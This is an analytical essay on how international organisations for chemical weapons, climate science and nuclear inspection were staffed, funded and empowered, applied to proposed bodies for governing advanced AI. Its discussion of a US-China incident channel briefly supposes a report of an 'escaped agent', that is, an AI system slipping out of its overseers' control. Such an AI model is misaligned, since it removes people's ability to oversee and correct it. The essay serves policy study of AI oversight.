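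Hardship pay is a rough measure. A city can be dangerous for reasons that also depress trade, and hardship pay doesn't measure how many people a secretariat employs. One exception to the pattern is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which is alive by Gray's test although its secretariat is in Jakarta and has little autonomy. A zombie organization can also become useful for another purpose, as a West African trade body did when it turned to peacekeeping.

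Gray adds that some forms of cooperation need no bureaucracy. If every country gains from using the same rule and none gains by breaking it, agreeing on the rule may be enough. A common format for reporting AI incidents is close to this case, but a limit on how fast companies may develop AI is not, because a country could get ahead by breaking it.

Studies that look further back find that a larger share of international organisations have died. By one count, 218 of the 561 that states have created since 1815 no longer exist. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, finds that outside shocks are a leading factor, and even good staff can't prevent a shock such as a war.

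### Autonomy on paper and in practice

States can grant an organisation independence in its charter and then take it back informally. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) tested whether this matters, using official assessments in which the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments rated 53 international organisations between them. Most of the organisations worked on development, health, education, humanitarian aid or the environment.

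Lall scored each organisation's autonomy from 0 to 6. An organisation gained points if its permanent staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the governing body's agenda. It also gained points if members decided by majority vote, so that no single state had a veto, and if some of its money came from non-state donors or its own earnings. He scored every organisation twice, once from its formal rules and once from its head's survey answers and its accounts.

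The scores for formal autonomy and autonomy in practice often differed, with a correlation of only 0.35. Each extra point of autonomy in practice was associated with an increase of about 11 points in the governments' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100. An extra point of formal autonomy was associated with an increase of about two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of staff had no clear link with the ratings once Lall controlled for autonomy in practice.

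His main example is two UN food agencies in Rome, each with about 4,000 full-time staff and considerable formal independence. In the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general is supposed to propose the programme of work, but committees of state delegates do this instead. The members nearly always decide by consensus, although the rules call for votes. In the World Food Programme, officials write the plans and the governing board mostly approves them. Among 50 organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

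The comparison makes the World Food Programme look somewhat better than it is, because food deliveries are easier to count, and harder to oppose, than agricultural reforms. States may also give more autonomy to organisations that already perform well. Lall tried to account for this by using only the variation in autonomy that he could predict from how technical each organisation's work was. The result held, but the method assumes that technical work improves performance only through autonomy, which he acknowledges he could not verify.

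Lall also found that organisations had more autonomy in practice when their work was technical and when they had outside partners with shared aims and independent resources. Delegates find it harder to bend a policy to their national interests when they cannot follow its details. Testing AI models is technical, but the companies that build the models hold much of the knowledge. Technical work would therefore protect an AI secretariat's autonomy only if its own staff understood the models well enough to contradict both the delegates and the developers.

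Funding raises a similar difficulty. Fees from developers would count as autonomy on Lall's scale, but the body would risk becoming dependent on those companies, just as a national regulator would.

Lall's finding on staff numbers is compatible with the American evidence that capable staff matter, because Lall counted people, while Bednar's measure also included their expertise and experience. A staff of 200 that must wait for delegates to write its work programme may achieve less than a staff of 50 that can start work on its own.

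### Two treaties with nearly the same members

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon, and nearly every country belongs to both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the chemical convention with about 500 employees and a budget of more than €80 million a year. The biological convention has only a four-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, and the whole treaty costs its members roughly $2 million a year, much of it for meetings.

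Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit the factories, about 240 in a normal year. They also watched governments destroy the stockpiles, and in July 2023 the United States eliminated the last of some 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

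The unit in Geneva organises meetings, helps countries write national laws and collects the yearly declarations that members promise to make about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Only a little over half of the members submit one. The unit can't inspect anything. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

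The results are weaker evidence for staff and money than they look, because the biological convention's small support unit is mostly a result of what states decided earlier. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, and the treaty gave nobody the means to find it. But states had agreed the treaty in 1972 without provisions for verification. They later negotiated for years over an inspection system and a permanent organisation to run it, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The support unit, set up in 2006, was roughly what remained possible. Governments gave inspectors to the treaty under which they were willing to be inspected, so the selection effect is about as strong here as it can be.

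A ban on biological weapons is also harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent, and the plants that make its ingredients are large. But a small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity in equipment that also makes vaccines. An inspector could therefore visit a laboratory, find nothing illegal and still not know what its staff intended. Giving the Geneva unit 500 staff would not solve this problem, and they would have no right to enter a laboratory.

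The OPCW has also had serious failures. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet its forces went on using chemical weapons. The inspectors helped establish that, which the biological unit could not have done in a similar case. The countries with the largest stockpiles paid for most of the destruction themselves, at a cost far above the OPCW's budget, so the inspectors don't deserve all the credit for it.

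AI falls somewhere between the two. The data centres that train the largest models are big, use a great deal of electricity and contain chips that few companies can make. In that respect they resemble chemical plants. A finished model resembles the bacteria, because anyone who gets the file can copy it. The same model can also find flaws in software, whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

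### Influence from an office of about a dozen

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows that a body can be influential with a small staff. Its secretariat in Geneva has about a dozen people, and its central budget is usually around 10 million Swiss francs or less. It does no research of its own and has no authority over governments. Yet its reports have supplied the scientific basis for climate negotiations since the first was published in 1990, and governments that otherwise disagree cite the same figures from them.

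People outside the secretariat do most of the work. More than 700 scientists wrote the panel's sixth assessment, which it completed in 2023. For the volume on physical science alone, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 reviewer comments. The panel did not pay the scientists, whose universities and research institutes kept paying their salaries. A few governments also pay for technical support units that help the authors.

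If each of 700 authors spends the equivalent of four months' full-time work on a seven-year assessment, their work adds up to about 233 years, or 33 full-time people in any given year. That hidden staff is nearly three times the size of the secretariat. This rough estimate leaves out the reviewers and support units, and many authors would say that four months is too low.

Government delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government cannot easily dismiss a text that its own officials accepted. However, the panel mostly influences what governments know and say, and global emissions have risen since 1990.

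An AI panel would have trouble copying this arrangement. Climate scientists mostly work for public institutions that value unpaid service, while many leading AI researchers work for the companies whose products the panel would assess. Experts on leave from a developer may know the most, but other governments would doubt their independence. Seven years is also far too long for a technology that changes quickly.

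At Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed to work towards a shared understanding of AI risks. The summit also produced an expert panel inspired by the IPCC, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its first report (Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). The panel has since published full reports in 2025 and 2026, with the British institute providing the secretariat. It works much faster than the IPCC, but governments do not approve its text line by line and so find it easier to ignore.

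### The testers' network and the UN panel

The AI safety institutes have their own international network, launched in 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its job is to develop common ways of testing models. It has no legal personality and no budget of its own, so its work depends on staff paid by the national institutes.

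The network has still done practical work. Members have tested the same models in several languages and compared the results, and in 2025 they did the same with AI agents. If two institutes get different results from the same test, they can find out whether the model or the testing method caused the difference. Gray's point about bureaucracy applies well here, since every institute gains from better methods and can share most of its own without loss. A coordinator and two or three full-time staff would probably be enough to keep records and plan exercises.

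The network was no help when Britain temporarily lost access to American models in September, because only one of the two members involved had influence over the developers.

The UN bodies have much wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. The panel is to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. UN officials support both bodies, drawing mainly on existing resources and voluntary contributions.

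In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, voted against and so has no obvious reason to help. The panel is also small for its task. If all 40 members gave it one day a week, it would have the equivalent of eight full-time people. They could summarise published research, but they would struggle to check a developer's claims or run their own tests. The panel needs many more contributing authors, and employers willing to lend them, more urgently than it needs powers.

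### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The signatories include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The organisation is to be independent and based in Shanghai, with a mandate to promote cooperation on AI and ensure that the technology is "beneficial, safe and fair".

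EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that, among the signatories, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, and its purpose is evidently to share the benefits of AI at least as much as to prevent harm. Accounts of the signing give no budget, staff numbers or voting rules.

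Gray's evidence suggests the organisation should be able to recruit staff, because Shanghai is a rich city. Lall's evidence is more worrying. A body that depends on one powerful member for its headquarters, and perhaps for most of its money, is vulnerable to pressure from that member, regardless of its charter. The same would be true of an organisation in Washington. An early sign of independence would be a critical report on a Chinese model, or substantial funding from several other countries.

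The Shanghai organisation may still become useful for safety. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download, and many developing countries use them. If the organisation gave testers from those countries access to new models and warned users about flaws, it would do work that the institutes' network, which did not include China among its founders, cannot easily do. But its mandate is so broad that failure would be hard to recognise. Gray could use trade as a measure, and outsiders will need an equivalent to tell whether the Shanghai organisation is more than a series of conferences.

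### A channel between two capitals and a compact for twenty

Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after their presidents met, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

This arrangement needs the least staff and structure. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, with a few operators at each end and no secretariat. An AI channel would still need someone in each capital who can quickly judge whether a report of an escaped agent is true and who knows which minister to alert. It also depends on both sides wanting to talk, which more staff would not change. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's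 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Britain wants a broader agreement through the G20, the group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027. In September Burnham told the UN he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). He now calls the plan the Manchester Compact and hopes leaders will approve it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

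IBTimes UK lists four safeguards in Britain's proposed compact. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The British institute is expected to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the compact is still only a British proposal, and it aims to set limits on acceptable risk rather than to stop development.

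Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups set principles that each country then put into practice itself. He says the method "worked" (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)), and G20 members did tighten their rules for banks even though the group has no permanent secretariat. But they already had central banks and financial regulators with thousands of skilled staff, and the crisis had frightened all their governments at once. In 2009 they also turned an older forum into a more lasting body, the Financial Stability Board, whose small secretariat in Basel tracks what members have done but cannot compel them to act.

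Few G20 countries have an AI institution comparable to a central bank. A government that signed the compact without having its own institute could not assess a developer's safety plan itself, and would have to borrow testers or rely on another country's assessment. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise for independent evaluation, which would help as long as the institute keeps its access to American models.

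The compact would also need a way to continue when a later host has other priorities. In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) observes that by the June 2025 summit, the safety of the most advanced models was mostly absent from the discussions, and the leaders' statement on AI concentrated on prosperity. A secretariat of 10 or 15 people could not force a later host to make safety a priority, but publishing each member's progress every year would make neglect easier to see.

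| Arrangement | Who takes part | Staff and money | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Ten founding members, without China | National institutes lend staff; no budget of its own | Compare tests and agree on methods |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members in the dialogue | UN officials, existing resources and voluntary contributions | Report on evidence; discuss policy |
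| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | No figures in accounts of the signing | Promote cooperation; no reported power to inspect |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Officials from each side | Exchange warnings and views |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | G20 members, if they agree | None yet; the British institute is drafting standards | Set common principles for members to apply at home |

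### An atomic energy agency for AI

None of these bodies could demand entry to a data centre. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI systems, and Guterres said soon afterwards that he favoured the idea. A UN advisory body was more cautious in 2024 and did not yet recommend an agency.

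The IAEA, in Vienna, has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, plus voluntary contributions. More than a third of the regular budget is spent on inspecting nuclear material, and the rest on other work such as nuclear safety and the use of radiation in medicine. The agency's inspectors make roughly 3,000 visits a year. They count nuclear material, put seals and cameras on equipment, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

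The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection rights come from agreements with each state. Countries without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the agency check all the nuclear material they declare. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, but it applies only to states that separately accept it. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. If the agency finds that a country has broken its agreement, its board can report the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself.

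| | OPCW | Biological convention's unit | Climate panel | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 500 | Four | About a dozen, plus hundreds of unpaid authors | About 2,500 |
| Yearly budget | More than €80 million | About $2 million for the whole treaty | Usually around 10 million Swiss francs or less | More than €400 million |
| Inspections | Yes | No | No | Yes, under agreements with states |
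| Main limit | Members have never used challenge inspections | No right to verify anything | Influences what governments know, not what they must do | States can refuse access or expel inspectors |

Nuclear inspection relies on physical facts that have no equivalent in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so inspectors know what quantity they must not lose track of. Plutonium is also hard to make, and a country that gives some away has less left. Nobody can say how much computing makes a model dangerous, and that amount would fall as training methods improved.

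Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. Inspectors could count them, and researchers have proposed that chips keep records that inspectors could use to check what a data centre had trained. These records might show that a company ran a very large training job, but not whether the finished model was safe. Someone would still have to test the model, which would require access to trade secrets, and developers and their governments would worry that some inspectors were spies.

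Staffing would be the easier part. Under the assumptions of the British budget exercise, an agency that tested 40 models a year would need about 109 evaluators, at a cost of roughly £33 million. Data-centre inspectors, translators and security would add to that, and such evaluators would be hard to recruit. The testing would cost less than half of what the OPCW spends, and very little compared with what AI companies invest. The lack of any agreement to let the agency in is a stronger objection than its cost.

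In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which an international body would check whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, much as the UN's aviation agency audits countries' oversight of air safety. Countries that met the standard could restrict trade in AI products and chips with those that failed. The body would not need to enter every laboratory, and national testers would keep most of their work. But it would need several countries to have regulators strong enough to be worth auditing, and today only the EU has strong powers over the most advanced models.

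The IAEA also took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work came into force only in 1970. A similar delay would put full AI inspections in the 2040s. Governments that want them sooner should pay for research on verification now, since negotiators cannot write rules for methods that nobody has tested.

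### Do states decide everything?

A sceptic could say that secretariats hardly matter because powerful states decide what any of these bodies can do, and there is plenty of evidence for this view. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and tested a bomb. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. It was right, but the United States still invaded within two weeks. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the climate panel and dozens of other international organisations.

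States can also try to remove a secretariat's leaders. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, and the members voted to dismiss him. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. In remarks about his later book on the subject, Lall calls for preventing powerful members from "capturing" institutions for their own foreign policy (University of Oxford).

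But if states decided everything, two organisations with almost the same members and formal rules should perform about equally well. The food agencies didn't, and Lall's wider comparison supports the same conclusion. Gray also found that staff quality and autonomy were associated with vitality among organisations whose members had similar interests. Neither study is conclusive, because both mostly cover work that doesn't threaten any great power's security. Many officials in Washington and Beijing would see limits on advanced AI as such a threat, so the sceptic's case is stronger for AI than for food aid or trade.

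Secretariats influence states most by limiting what they can credibly deny. When Syria's government denied using chemical weapons, OPCW investigators had samples and witnesses. In 2018 OPCW members voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation say who was responsible for such attacks. The inspectors made it harder for other states to claim that nothing had happened, though they did not make states willing to act. An AI body could do the same after a serious incident if it had the logs and people able to read them.

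The evidence favours starting with work that states already want done. The institutes' network could get a small permanent staff this year, and the UN panel could get funding for its authors. The Manchester Compact would benefit more from a dozen staff with the right to publish progress reports without each member's approval than from a long declaration. Members should let the staff draft the work programme and should decide routine matters by majority vote, since Lall links both to better results. They should also put the office where evaluators would like to live.

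In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, to tell a temporary dip from real decline. A new AI body has no past record, so its members would have to write down at the start what they expect each year, such as the number of joint tests, how quickly the body should circulate a warning, and how many members should report their incidents. Inspectors would come later, if the United States and China agreed to admit them. Until then, a large inspectorate would have little to do, as would a staff of 500 in the Geneva office of the biological weapons treaty.
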